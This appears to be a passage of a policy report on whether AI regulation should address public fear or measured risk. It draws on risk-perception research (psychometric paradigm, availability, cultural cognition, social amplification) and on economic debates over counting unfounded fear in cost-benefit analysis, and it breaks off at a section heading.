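# Should AI regulation target perceived insecurity or measured risk?

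## Feeling safe, being safe, and the choice facing AI regulation

How safe people feel can differ from how safe they are. Many American parents fear that their children will be abducted, so they keep them out of unsupervised public places and drive them where they need to go. In the Eticas Foundation's *Subjective insecurities*, Gemma Galdon points out that car accidents are among the main causes of accidental death for American children. These parents worry less when a child is in the car than when she is walking alone, even though almost no stranger means her harm and a crash is more likely to kill her than a kidnapper is.

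Governments that regulate a hazard have to decide whether they want to make people safer or make them feel safer. Some laws do one or the other, and many do a little of both. Legislators now face this choice over artificial intelligence, which worries a great many people and whose dangers are hard to measure. In this report, a hazard rule is one whose main expected benefit is a lower probability or severity of harm, and a reassurance rule is one whose main expected benefit is that people feel safer or trust a technology more. Whether AI regulation should target perceived insecurity or measured risk is, in practice, a question about how many of each kind to write, and at what cost.

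### Risk and expected loss

In everyday speech "risk" means, loosely, that something bad may happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several more exact meanings, and the one that regulators and engineers rely on most is an expectation value:

expected loss = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

When several harms are possible, one adds up the products. This use of "risk" entered risk analysis in 1975 with the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants. Some risk analysts now regard it as the only correct use.

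In his 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier gives figures for a case close to the mother's. He counts about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years, with about 4 million births a year, which makes the chance for any one baby about 1 in 375,000. If a hospital has 3,000 births a year and each abduction counts as the loss of one child, the expected loss is 3,000 × 1/375,000 = 0.008 children a year, or one child every 125 years. Infant mortality was 1 in 145, so the same calculation gives about 21 deaths a year among the same 3,000 babies. Expected loss measures the size of each problem, but where the hospital's next dollar does the most good also depends on how well the available remedies work.

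The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, also defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm (Article 3(2), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). This definition suits product safety, and the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk* gives a nearly identical one from the EU's 2023 general product safety regulation. It fits a law about AI less well. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the Act, starts from the puzzle that the definition implies numbers while the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement. More importantly here, Article 3 defines 68 terms, but harm is not one of them. The Act's definition of risk therefore cannot settle whether fear is a harm, and if it is, whatever frightens people is a risk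 under the Act.

### Security as a condition and as a feeling

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, gave the distinction its classic form. Security in an objective sense is the absence of threats to the things a nation values; in a subjective sense it is the absence of fear that someone will attack them. For individuals, objective security is being protected from harm and subjective security is feeling protected. Wolfers illustrated the gap with France after the First World War. The French demanded extra guarantees against Germany, and other members of the League of Nations, suspecting hysteria, wanted someone to evaluate France's security objectively. Wolfers doubted that anyone could. The chance of a future attack, he wrote, always remains a matter of subjective evaluation, even if hindsight sometimes shows who was wrong. (By 1940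 French apprehension looked a good deal less hysterical.)

Criminologists adopted the same two terms when surveys began to show that fear of crime does not rise and fall with crime. *The fallacy of objective security and its consequences* (Guillén-Lasierra, 2021) cites a Catalan survey of 2016–2017 in which victimisation had risen by almost 5% but respondents felt slightly safer. In Germany, a 2017 survey found that people felt less secure during a sustained fall in crime. Officials tend to treat the crime figures as real and people's feelings as imaginary. Francesc Guillén-Lasierra, who works at the Catalan interior department, thinks they are mistaken, because people select what gets counted at every stage of producing the "objective" figures.

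Police figures include a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. In the Catalan survey, victims had reported only 29.1% of crimes. Many who did not report a crime thought it was too minor or that the police could do little about it. The figures also depend on what police chiefs tell officers to look for. A campaign against one offence raises the recorded number of that offence, much as screening for colon cancer raises the recorded number of cancers. Legislators also affect the figures by deciding what counts as a crime. Guillén-Lasierra imagines a parliament that bans alcohol, as the United States once did. Drinking might well fall, but recorded offences would jump and the country would look less secure. Repealing the ban would improve the figures even if everyone drank more. Victim surveys correct some of these problems but introduce their own selection effects,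 because respondents decide what to call a crime and murder victims cannot be surveyed.

These objections show that the counts are selective, but there is still something real to count. Anyone who says that the police hear of 29.1% of crimes has already estimated how many real crimes the police figures miss. The alcohol example depends on legislators' power to create offences. They cannot create or abolish deaths in the same way, so the objection is weaker for mortality figures than for crime figures. Guillén-Lasierra himself keeps the police statistics, observing that many arrests for burglary are unlikely to coincide with few burglaries. An authority that ignores the figures also cannot tell whether residents are afraid because of assaults or because the street lamps are out, which call for different remedies.

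"Measured risk" is therefore a better term than "objective risk". It means an estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, based on data, tests or structured expert judgement that others can check. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, whether or not the data support that judgement.

### Four roles for fear in law

How much weight a regulator should give perceived risk depends on how one understands fear. Writers on law and risk have given fear four roles, and they often switch between them.

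Fear can be a harm in itself. In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects what he calls the pure safety conception, on which people are secure as long as nothing is likely to kill or injure them. Someone who lives in "shivering terror" for a long time but is never hurt turns out to have been safe, but she could not make plans or enjoy anything in the meantime. Waldron therefore counts reducing fear as an independent part of security, even when the fear exceeds the danger. He also recognizes a difficulty with this view. He imagines Americans in 2006 fearing terrorism as much as would have been reasonable if attacks were as frequent as in Israel. A government that ignores their fear is condescending, but one that acts on it may do great wrong to others, for example if only locking up all young Muslim men would calm them. Waldron does not resolve this difficulty. He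 thinks it is part of the concept of security and that theorists should not define it away.

Fear can also be evidence of a danger that experts have missed. The British government believed that BSE, or "mad cow disease", posed only a remote risk to people, and it concentrated on preventing an alarmist over-reaction. On 20 March 1996 it announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that the government had not lied, but that its "campaign of reassurance was a mistake" and the public felt betrayed. Experts have a reason to be slow to recognise such dangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists mind a false alarm more than a missed effect, so they demand strong proof before accepting that a new effect exists. That standard works for textbooks, but it is too strict for an airline that suspects an engine defect. Public fear is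 still weaker evidence than an engineer's suspicion. Its value depends on how often such fears prove right, which cannot be judged from one famous case.

On another view, fear expresses a preference that democratic government should respect. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, compares three theories of how people judge risk:

- The "rational weigher" adds up costs and benefits competently, and emotion is a by-product of the result.
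- The "irrational weigher" lets emotion stand in for the sum and gets it wrong, which is a reason to hand regulation to experts whom politicians cannot easily pressure.
- The "cultural evaluator" uses emotion to perceive what an activity means in the light of her values, which is a reason for law to give her reaction at least some weight.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids officials to simply dismiss popular perceptions of risk as failures of reasoning. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar they were answering, disagrees. Much of this dispute seems to depend on whether people would still hold a given fear after learning the facts. A parent who stops worrying about abduction after seeing the figures had made a mistake, but one who accepts the figures and still wants strangers kept away from the school gate is expressing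 a preference about how she wants to live.

Lastly, fear changes how people behave, which can cause harm or prevent it. Guillén-Lasierra gives the example of air passengers who panic in harmless turbulence, leave their seats and get hurt, since most people injured in turbulence aren't wearing a seat belt. He also borrows a distinction between functional fear, which gets people to lock their doors and drive sober, and dysfunctional fear, which keeps them at home. Telling the two apart requires looking at what people do. In the Mexican state of Morelos, 12-to-19-year-olds felt the least safe of any age group but changed their routines the least.

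The role fear plays affects what a regulator should do. Suppose abductions almost never happen in a town, but parents dread them, and the council is considering uniformed patrols outside schools. If fear is a harm, perceived insecurity is a proper target in its own right, and the patrols do good by making parents less anxious, even though no child was in danger. If fear is evidence, the council should first find out whether families know of attempts that were never reported to the police. If it finds none, the case for patrols fails, because the target is measured risk. If fear is a preference, the council should weigh the parents' wishes alongside those of neighbours who dislike uniforms at a school gate, and the abduction rate informs the decision without settling it. If fear matters because it changes behaviour, the council should count how many parents drive their children to school.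 Patrols are then worth paying for if they persuade enough parents to let their children walk and walking is safer than driving. The target is again measured risk, but the council might have good reason to calm parents, or to frighten them where walking is more dangerous.

### Two questions for sorting rules

Most rules affect both how safe people are and how safe they feel, and their sponsors have good reason to describe them as protective. To sort them, it helps to ask whether a rule would be worth keeping if it calmed nobody, and whether it would be if it prevented no harm.

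Hand-washing on a maternity ward is a hazard rule because it would be worth enforcing even if no parent ever noticed it. Schneier describes another measure on the same ward, an electronic tag on each baby's ankle that sets off an alarm at the door. He thinks hospitals use the tags mainly to reassure mothers. Even if the tags prevented no abductions, they would let parents relax while a doctor takes the baby away for tests. If they calmed nobody, their cost would have to be justified by preventing some fraction of those 0.008 abductions a year. The tags are therefore a reassurance rule. Schneier calls them "security theater", meaning visible measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer, but he defends them as a cheap way to comfort people who are more frightened than the facts warrant.

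For some rules, the answer to both questions is yes, and the larger benefit determines the label. If both answers are no, a rule is worth having only if its two benefits together exceed its cost.

In the second question, "harm" means harm from the feared hazard itself. The definition is this narrow because reassurance can prevent other harms by changing how people behave. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Guard stood in American airports with, Schneier notes, no bullets in their guns. If the sight of them persuaded travellers to fly instead of using a more dangerous means of transport, it may have saved lives. That benefit would have come entirely from reassurance, so it counts as an effect of reassurance rather than a reduction in harm from terrorism.

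People who disagree about the facts will classify the same rule differently. Schneier considers tamper-resistant packaging for medicines largely theatre, because a poisoner can push a syringe through the seal. A regulator who believes that seals deter casual poisoners would call the same requirement a hazard rule, and only evidence about how poisoners behave could settle the disagreement.

The label also can't settle whether a reassurance rule is a good one, because it covers both the ankle tags and the British campaign over BSE. By Schneier's standard, theatre helps when it brings people's feelings closer to the real danger and does damage when it leaves them calmer than they should be. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report on one of his talks, records an audience member's worry that a measure which rightly calms people today may keep them calm after the danger has grown.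 To apply the standard, now or later, somebody has to know how large the danger is.

Regulators most need measurements for the gravest AI risks, mass death or the loss of human control over AI systems, but these have no record to count from. Fear of AI is widespread, so many people would welcome reassurance, and if fear is a harm, the benefit would be large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts failure rates that engineers infer from long experience of a component with experts' guesses about a new type of component. Estimates of these catastrophic risks are at best like those guesses. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a million, the expected loss is between 1,000 deaths a year and one. Schneier could call the parents' fear excessive because he had 22 years of abductions to divide by the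 number of births. Nobody has such data for the loss of control over AI, so nobody can show by counting that the public is too frightened of it, or not frightened enough.

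## Why some dangers frighten people more than others

Cars kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet people tend to rate nuclear power as more dangerous. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tried to find out why. They asked people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then looked for the few factors behind the ratings. This method became known as the psychometric paradigm. Researchers who study public fear of a technology still usually start with it, although critics think it explains much less than it seems to.

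### Thirty hazards and nine scales

For the first study, published in 1978, Fischhoff and his colleagues recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They asked them about thirty activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Those who judged risk ranked the thirty by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest. Everyone then rated all thirty from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as how voluntary the risk is and whether people can think about it calmly. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 American adults and almost the same wording, and published the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

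Many of the scales overlap. In the 2013 data, hazards that seemed involuntary also tended to seem uncontrollable, and those that seemed unknown to science nearly always seemed unknown to the people exposed to them. Factor analysis uses this overlap to summarize the nine scales with fewer numbers. The researchers average each hazard's ratings over all participants, correlate the scales with one another across the thirty hazards, and compute the weighted combination of scales that captures the most variation, called the first factor. The second factor captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. Each scale contributes one unit of variance, for a total of nine. In 2013 the first factor captured 4.23 units (47%) and the second 3.31 (37%), so two numbers per hazard could replace nine with a loss of only 16% of the variance.

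A scale's "loading" is its correlation with a factor. Researchers name each factor based on the scales that load heavily on it, and these two became known as "unknown" and "dread". The table labels each scale by its high end.

| Scale | Unknown, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
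| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | −0.88 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Psychologists now use "dread risk" to mean a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and that they fear more than its death toll suggests. This description fits the 2013 data better than the original 1978 data. In 1978 the second factor was mostly about whether a mishap would be fatal, and involuntariness and lack of control were grouped with the factor for unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples are too small for a proper comparison, but the characteristics grouped under each factor clearly aren't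 fixed.

"Dread" has predicted perceived risk better than "unknown". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence. The nine scales together predicted 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk. Most of this predictive power came from a single component resembling dread, which had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second component mattered little more than the third or fourth and did not match the old "unknown" factor. In the 2013 replication, hazards that scored high on "unknown" were rated less risky on average, since people rated familiar hazards such as handguns and smoking near the top. Newness did raise perceived risk once the other eight scales were held constant. Still, the evidence for the popular claim that people fear whatever is new and mysterious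 is weak.

### Where laypeople and experts placed nuclear power

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how three lay groups and fifteen professional risk assessors ranked thirty hazards. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts considered X-rays riskier than the League members did, ranking them seventh rather than 22nd.

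Technical estimates of yearly deaths existed for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths, whereas lay ratings followed them only loosely. Laypeople not knowing the death tolls can't fully explain this difference. According to Fischhoff's *Risk: A Guide to Controversy* (1989), laypeople gave figures fairly similar to the experts' when they estimated deaths in an average year, but quite different answers when asked about "risk".

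For nuclear power, much of the difference came from how many deaths people imagined in a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in a given year. That accident adds 3,300 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 0.002 deaths a year, to the expected loss. If it killed 100,000 people at the same odds, it would add 0.05. The disagreement therefore barely changes the expected loss, but it matters a great deal to someone who cares about the worst case. Part of the disagreement may also come from definitions, because "prompt" deaths exclude cancers that appear years later.

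The experts are a less reliable benchmark than they seem. Sjöberg (2002) argues in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* that they were generalists who could not have known thirty different hazards well. His own studies of specialists found that nuclear experts rated the risk of nuclear power far lower than the public did, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food experts likewise differed from the public mainly on the risks they were responsible for. Specialists may rate those risks lower because they know them best or because they have a stake in thinking them small, and a regulator cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

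When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated a 1978 survey in 2013, handguns had overtaken nuclear power in perceived risk, with average scores of 77 and 64. The overall ranking had changed little (a rank correlation of 0.83), and people still dreaded nuclear power more than anything else on the list. But they did not always want the risks they rated highest reduced. On average, they found the current risk from handguns roughly acceptable, though this may hide sharp disagreement, while they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. In 1978, people had wanted larger reductions for the hazards they rated as riskier. In 2013, that relationship was too weak to be statistically significant, so ranking hazards by perceived risk would have been a poor guide to how much people wanted each one reduced.

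### How much do the factors explain?

The main methodological complaint is that the model's supporters analyze average ratings. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so the remaining data look orderly. Sjöberg argues that the model explains about 20% of the variation in individual ratings, not the 60% or more that its supporters report.

An invented example shows how both figures can come from the same data. In it, differences between hazards contribute one unit of variance to people's risk ratings, and personal differences and noise contribute three. Dread accounts for 80% of the differences between hazards, so it explains 0.8 of the 4 units, or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 75 people reduces the contribution of personal differences and noise from 3 units to 0.04. Dread then explains 0.8 of 1.04 units, or 77%, of the variance in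 the averages, although it predicts each person's ratings no better than before.

Defenders replied that the critics had changed two things at once. Most studies that used individual ratings instead of averages also tried to explain why one person is more frightened than another, rather than why one hazard frightens people more than another. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) separated these changes using ratings from Santiago, Chile, and found that each lowered the share of variation explained by a similar amount. More recently, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found the two factors again in the averaged ratings of 382 people but only modest support for them in individual ratings.

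I think the reply succeeds for the question the original researchers asked. A legislature that wants to know which technologies will alarm the public can use averages, but it should not assume that they describe how a typical citizen thinks. Sjöberg's other objection is harder to answer. People may call a hazard risky because they dread it, but he thinks it more likely that they dread it because they already consider it risky. Correlations between two ratings that the same people gave in the same session can't show which is the cause.

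### Availability, affect and neglected probabilities

Experiments on how people judge frequency and probability offer more direct evidence of what causes these fears. People who use the availability heuristic judge an event to be common if they can easily recall or imagine it. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) describe an experiment in which people learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought that pregnancy, birth and abortion together killed about as many people as diabetes, which in fact killed about 80 times as many. The causes they overestimated tended to be dramatic, such as homicides and fires, and those they underestimated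 tended to kill one person at a time without making news.

Availability predicts this pattern, though the experiment measured people's estimates and not how easily they remembered examples. Sjöberg (2000) concludes in *Factors in Risk Perception* that availability accounts for only a minor part of perceived risk.

Affect, in this literature, means a quick feeling that something is good or bad. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% refused. The probability is the same, but "20 of every 100" seems to make readers picture actual violent patients. If people judge risk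 by such feelings, they should also tend to think technologies they like are both useful and safe. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey did find a very strong inverse relationship between perceived benefit and perceived risk when the same people rated both.

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, so people took the odds into account. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. By the expected-loss formula, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance, but the median answer was 70 times that. The payments were hypothetical, and part of the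 $7 might have been for relief from worry, which is a real benefit if fear is itself a harm. Still, a rule that cut the chance of such a shock from 99% to 1% would remove nearly all of the risk while leaving people almost as afraid.

### Worldview

These mechanisms are meant to apply to nearly everyone, so they don't explain why neighbours who watch the same news fear different things. Dan Kahan and his colleagues attribute this to what they call cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of their groups. Their surveys place people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to distrust commerce, readily believe that industry is poisoning the air, while hierarchical individualists resist this claim because accepting it would invite restrictions on activities they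 value.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) studied how Americans judged nanotechnology, which few of them knew much about at the time. Worldview made little difference to how people weighed its risks and benefits when they received no information, but opinion split along cultural lines among those who read the same balanced account. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) then surveyed 1,540 Americans about climate change and found that cultural groups disagreed most among the people with the greatest scientific literacy and skill with numbers. This suggests that fear is not mainly a matter of ignorance, because if it were, the best-informed people should have disagreed least.

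Earlier attempts to link worldview to risk did poorly. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* reports that the older "cultural theory" scales explained only about 5% of perceived risk, and up to 10% in a few cases. These percentages don't refute Kahan, because he uses different scales and his best evidence is the direction in which people's views shift when they learn something. They do suggest that worldview matters much more for politically contested hazards than for, say, bicycles.

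### How alarm spreads

People learn about most hazards from others, who select and slant what they pass on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares this to a stereo receiver that strengthens some signals and weakens others. Social amplification is the process by which media, groups and institutions increase or reduce the public response to a hazard. The paper divides this process into two stages.

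In the first stage, information about an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends. People tend to respond more strongly when there is more coverage, when experts disagree openly, and when the coverage is dramatic or uses symbols like the mushroom cloud. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the public heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days.

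The second stage is interpretation. People judge the danger using mental shortcuts and their own values, and political groups take up the issue and harden their positions. Some places and products acquire a stigma, and people avoid them. People also consider what an event suggests about future dangers, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, but a small reactor accident suggests that nobody has the technology under control and that worse may follow.

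People then act on their interpretation, and the effects spread beyond the original event. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. The Three Mile Island accident probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation, ruinous costs for the plant's owner and greater opposition to nuclear power. Amplified fear can also change the physical danger. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the riskiest phases of operation.

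The process also works in reverse. Kasperson and colleagues list radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that caused relatively little public concern. They have no way to predict which hazards will cause great concern and which will cause little, and they call their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework". The accident at Three Mile Island can't have created the fear of nuclear power, since League members had already ranked it as the greatest risk in a study published the year before. Sjöberg adds that research had not clearly shown that media content causes perceived risk.

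### Mistakes, or a richer idea of risk

Slovic and colleagues defend the two main interpretations of these findings in the same paper. They argue that people's perceptions of probability are sometimes distorted. But when they discuss what people mean by "risky", they conclude that the lay model of risk is "much richer" than that of most technical experts. These claims are compatible because someone can misjudge how many people a hazard kills and still have good reasons to care about more than the death toll.

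Consent is one reason. Many people would accept more danger on a ski slope than from a dam above their house. Fairness is another, since those who bear a risk may not be those who profit from it. A third is the potential for catastrophe. A hazard that kills ten people every year has the same expected loss as one that kills a thousand people once a century, but the second might destroy an entire town, so someone can prefer the first without having miscalculated.

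It is less clear whether people hold these values firmly enough for regulators to rely on them. Commercial flying is voluntary for a holidaymaker but perhaps not for an employee whose job requires it. Slovic and colleagues also point out that people may strongly object to catastrophic losses while knowing that a plane crash that kills 500 people moves them no more than one that kills 300. Fischhoff himself warns against assuming that society should apply a double standard to involuntary or catastrophic risks. Dread predicts people's ratings, but that doesn't show they would want it to count if they thought about it. The person who offers $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, for example, might be embarrassed by the amount.

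As with the parents who fear abduction, much depends on how much of the fear would remain if people knew the facts. For nuclear power, some of it probably would. Laypeople's estimates of deaths in an ordinary year were already close to the experts' figures, so they must have ranked nuclear power as highly risky for other reasons. One was the belief that a disaster would kill 100,000 people, a factual belief that evidence could change. Whether officials should act on the fear that remains after correction is a separate dispute, which recurs throughout the history of safety regulation.

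### The case against "actual" risk

Fischhoff thinks it is wrong to describe these disagreements as conflicts between actual and perceived risk. His guide appeared as an appendix to a report by the US National Research Council, whose committee presented it as one member's view. "Although there are actual risks, nobody knows what they are," he writes. Every estimate includes some judgement by the scientists who produced it, for example about which studies to trust or how to extrapolate from rats to people. He therefore sees the conflict as one between two sets of perceptions, those of leading scientists in their own field and those of everyone else. Kasperson and colleagues similarly deny that there is any such thing as "true" as opposed to "distorted" risk.

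Expert and public estimates of risk both involve judgement, but that doesn't make them equally reliable for every hazard. People who thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did were wrong by a factor of about 15, and disputes over how doctors fill in death certificates couldn't plausibly explain that gap. Kasperson and colleagues also need a baseline, because nobody can say that society has amplified a signal without some idea of its original strength. In practice, they use the experts' assessment.

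Fischhoff's own account is more qualified than his slogan. He says judgement matters least when experts only assess whether a study competently followed established methods. It matters more when they must combine dissimilar studies or extrapolate, and it "becomes all" when there are no credible data. He finds it hard to justify using the public's view of the facts when laypeople have no source of information except the experts, but he thinks lay knowledge should change the estimate when laypeople know something the experts don't. During an inquiry into a proposed pipeline in Canada's Mackenzie Valley, for example, indigenous residents of the far north described dangers from moving pack ice that the planners had not known about.

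The hazards in *Rating the Risks* are a good test of the distinction between measured and perceived risk because the evidence behind them varied so much. The distinction is sound for handguns and commercial aviation, where the death figures came from counts of known victims. The figure for nuclear power came from uncertain inferences about processes that scientists only partly understood, so a critic could reasonably dispute it by disputing the inferences. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein could find no estimate for food colouring, so an expert who called it safe was offering an informed opinion that nobody could check against a death count.

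Experts may know more than the public in such cases, but they don't necessarily judge their own uncertainty better. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. All seven ranges missed it. If each range had independently had a 50% chance of being right, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

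## Whether unfounded fear should count in cost-benefit analysis

Some fears persist after regulators explain the evidence, and regulators must then decide whether calming people is worth public money. In a cost-benefit analysis, an agency estimates a rule's costs and the dollar value of its benefits, and favours the rule if the benefits are larger. If the rule would calm frightened people, the agency has to put a value on that effect, because leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero.

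### Trouble in Happyville

Economists have argued about this using an imaginary town. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine being the town's Director of Environmental Protection. Happyville has 1,000 adults, and its drinking water naturally contains a substance that all of them believe may be responsible for the town's above-average cancer rate. They insist on an expensive treatment system, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year for it.

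The director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at doses much higher than the residents get. Nobody could prove that it is harmless, but each of the ten would stake their professional reputation that it is. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

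Portney asks whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1,000,000, nothing, or something in between. Economists generally measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which points to the full $1,000,000. Anyone who cares only about preventing cancer will answer zero. The choice is hard to avoid because, in the story, the experts are independent, better communication has already failed, and the residents really would pay. Portney gives no answer of his own and invites readers to send him theirs. "Imagined risks", from the title of Robert Pollak's later article *Imagined Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998), is a useful name for hazards like this one, which people fear although the best evidence points to no danger.

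Portney then changes the story. Now a company has put the substance in the water, somebody has sued the company, and the $1,000 figure comes from a state-of-the-art survey. The experts still find no evidence that the substance causes cancer. Portney asks whether a reader who answered $1,000,000 to the first question would make the company pay that much a year in damages.

One can consistently say no, because benefits depend on how much better off the residents would be, while damages also depend on whether the company wronged them. Courts have often refused to compensate fear alone. But the second question is awkward for anyone who answered a million only because people may spend their own money as they like. That is a good reason to let the residents buy a treatment plant, though it doesn't show that the plant would do them a million dollars' worth of good. Rules for AI developers are closer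 to the lawsuit than to the original story, because the developers pay first and the frightened public is affected only indirectly, through higher prices or lost products.

### Pricing fear by the day

The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues that unfounded fear should have some weight in cost-benefit analysis. American safety agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, commonly count deaths, illnesses and injuries as costs but almost never count fear. In *Fear Assessment*, Adler (2004) finds this puzzling because anxiety makes people's lives worse and these agencies regulate many of the things people fear most, including toxic waste, food additives and radiation. Economists have put prices on the existence of species, hunters' enjoyment and clear views, but they have written almost nothing about how to price fear.

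Adler proposes that agencies count fear the way they already count headaches and coughs. An agency would predict how many "fear-days" a rule would remove, then multiply that number by a standard price per fear-day. Researchers would set the price through contingent valuation, which means interviewing people about what they would pay for something that isn't sold on a market.

Suppose each adult in Happyville has 20 fear-days a year and the interviews yield a price of $10 a day. Fear then costs each resident $200 a year and the town $200,000. That is much less than the $1 million the residents would pay, because part of each person's $1,000 is for preventing cancers that the water doesn't cause. Pricing the fear-days separately lets an agency count the fear without counting the mistaken belief behind it.

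### When both kinds of risk affect wellbeing

Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, builds a similar idea into a general model in which people's wellbeing depends on both objective and perceived risk. Perceived risk matters partly because fear is unpleasant and partly because people act on their beliefs. An earlier version, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes means a degree of paternalism.

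The following algebra is a simplified illustration of the approach, not the paper's own. Let p be the true yearly probability that the hazard harms a resident, L the loss in dollars if it does, q the probability she perceives, and F(q) the yearly cost of her fear. If a town of n residents spends S on safety and I on information, the total cost to the town is:

n × [p × L + F(q)] + S + I

Spending on safety lowers p, and it also lowers q if people notice and believe it. Information lowers only q, at least where people are too frightened. The town minimises its total cost by raising each kind of spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

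- **Safety:** n × (reduction in p × L + reduction in F) = 1 for the last dollar spent
- **Information:** n × (reduction in F) = 1 for the last dollar spent

In Happyville, the probability of harm is zero as far as anyone can tell, so the case for a treatment plant rests on how much it would calm people. An information campaign could provide the same benefit, perhaps more cheaply.

For a hazard that people ignore, such as radon in their homes, the fear term is close to zero but p × L is unchanged. Counting fear this way can therefore strengthen the case for spending on safety without weakening the case for preventing real harm that people don't fear. An agency that relied on willingness to pay instead would leave people exposed to real dangers they think are negligible, because they would offer almost nothing to remove them.

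When people can do something about a hazard, the information rule must also count how information changes their choices. Johansson-Stenman's main example of a corrective tax is a tax on fatty food. If a burger does $2 of expected damage to a diner's health and she thinks it does 50 cents, a tax of $1.50 would make her choose as though she knew the truth. Telling her the truth would also improve her choice, but it would make her more anxious, so the calculation should include both effects. If she could do nothing about the hazard, learning of it would only make her more anxious.

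That last implication is uncomfortable, and the illustration also doesn't distinguish honest reassurance from a convincing lie. The British government's reassurances about BSE presumably calmed some people for a while, but they left the public feeling betrayed. A regulator who expects to need the public's trust again should subtract the damage to its credibility from the benefit of reassurance, though that damage is probably harder to estimate than the fear.

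### The populist and the paternalist

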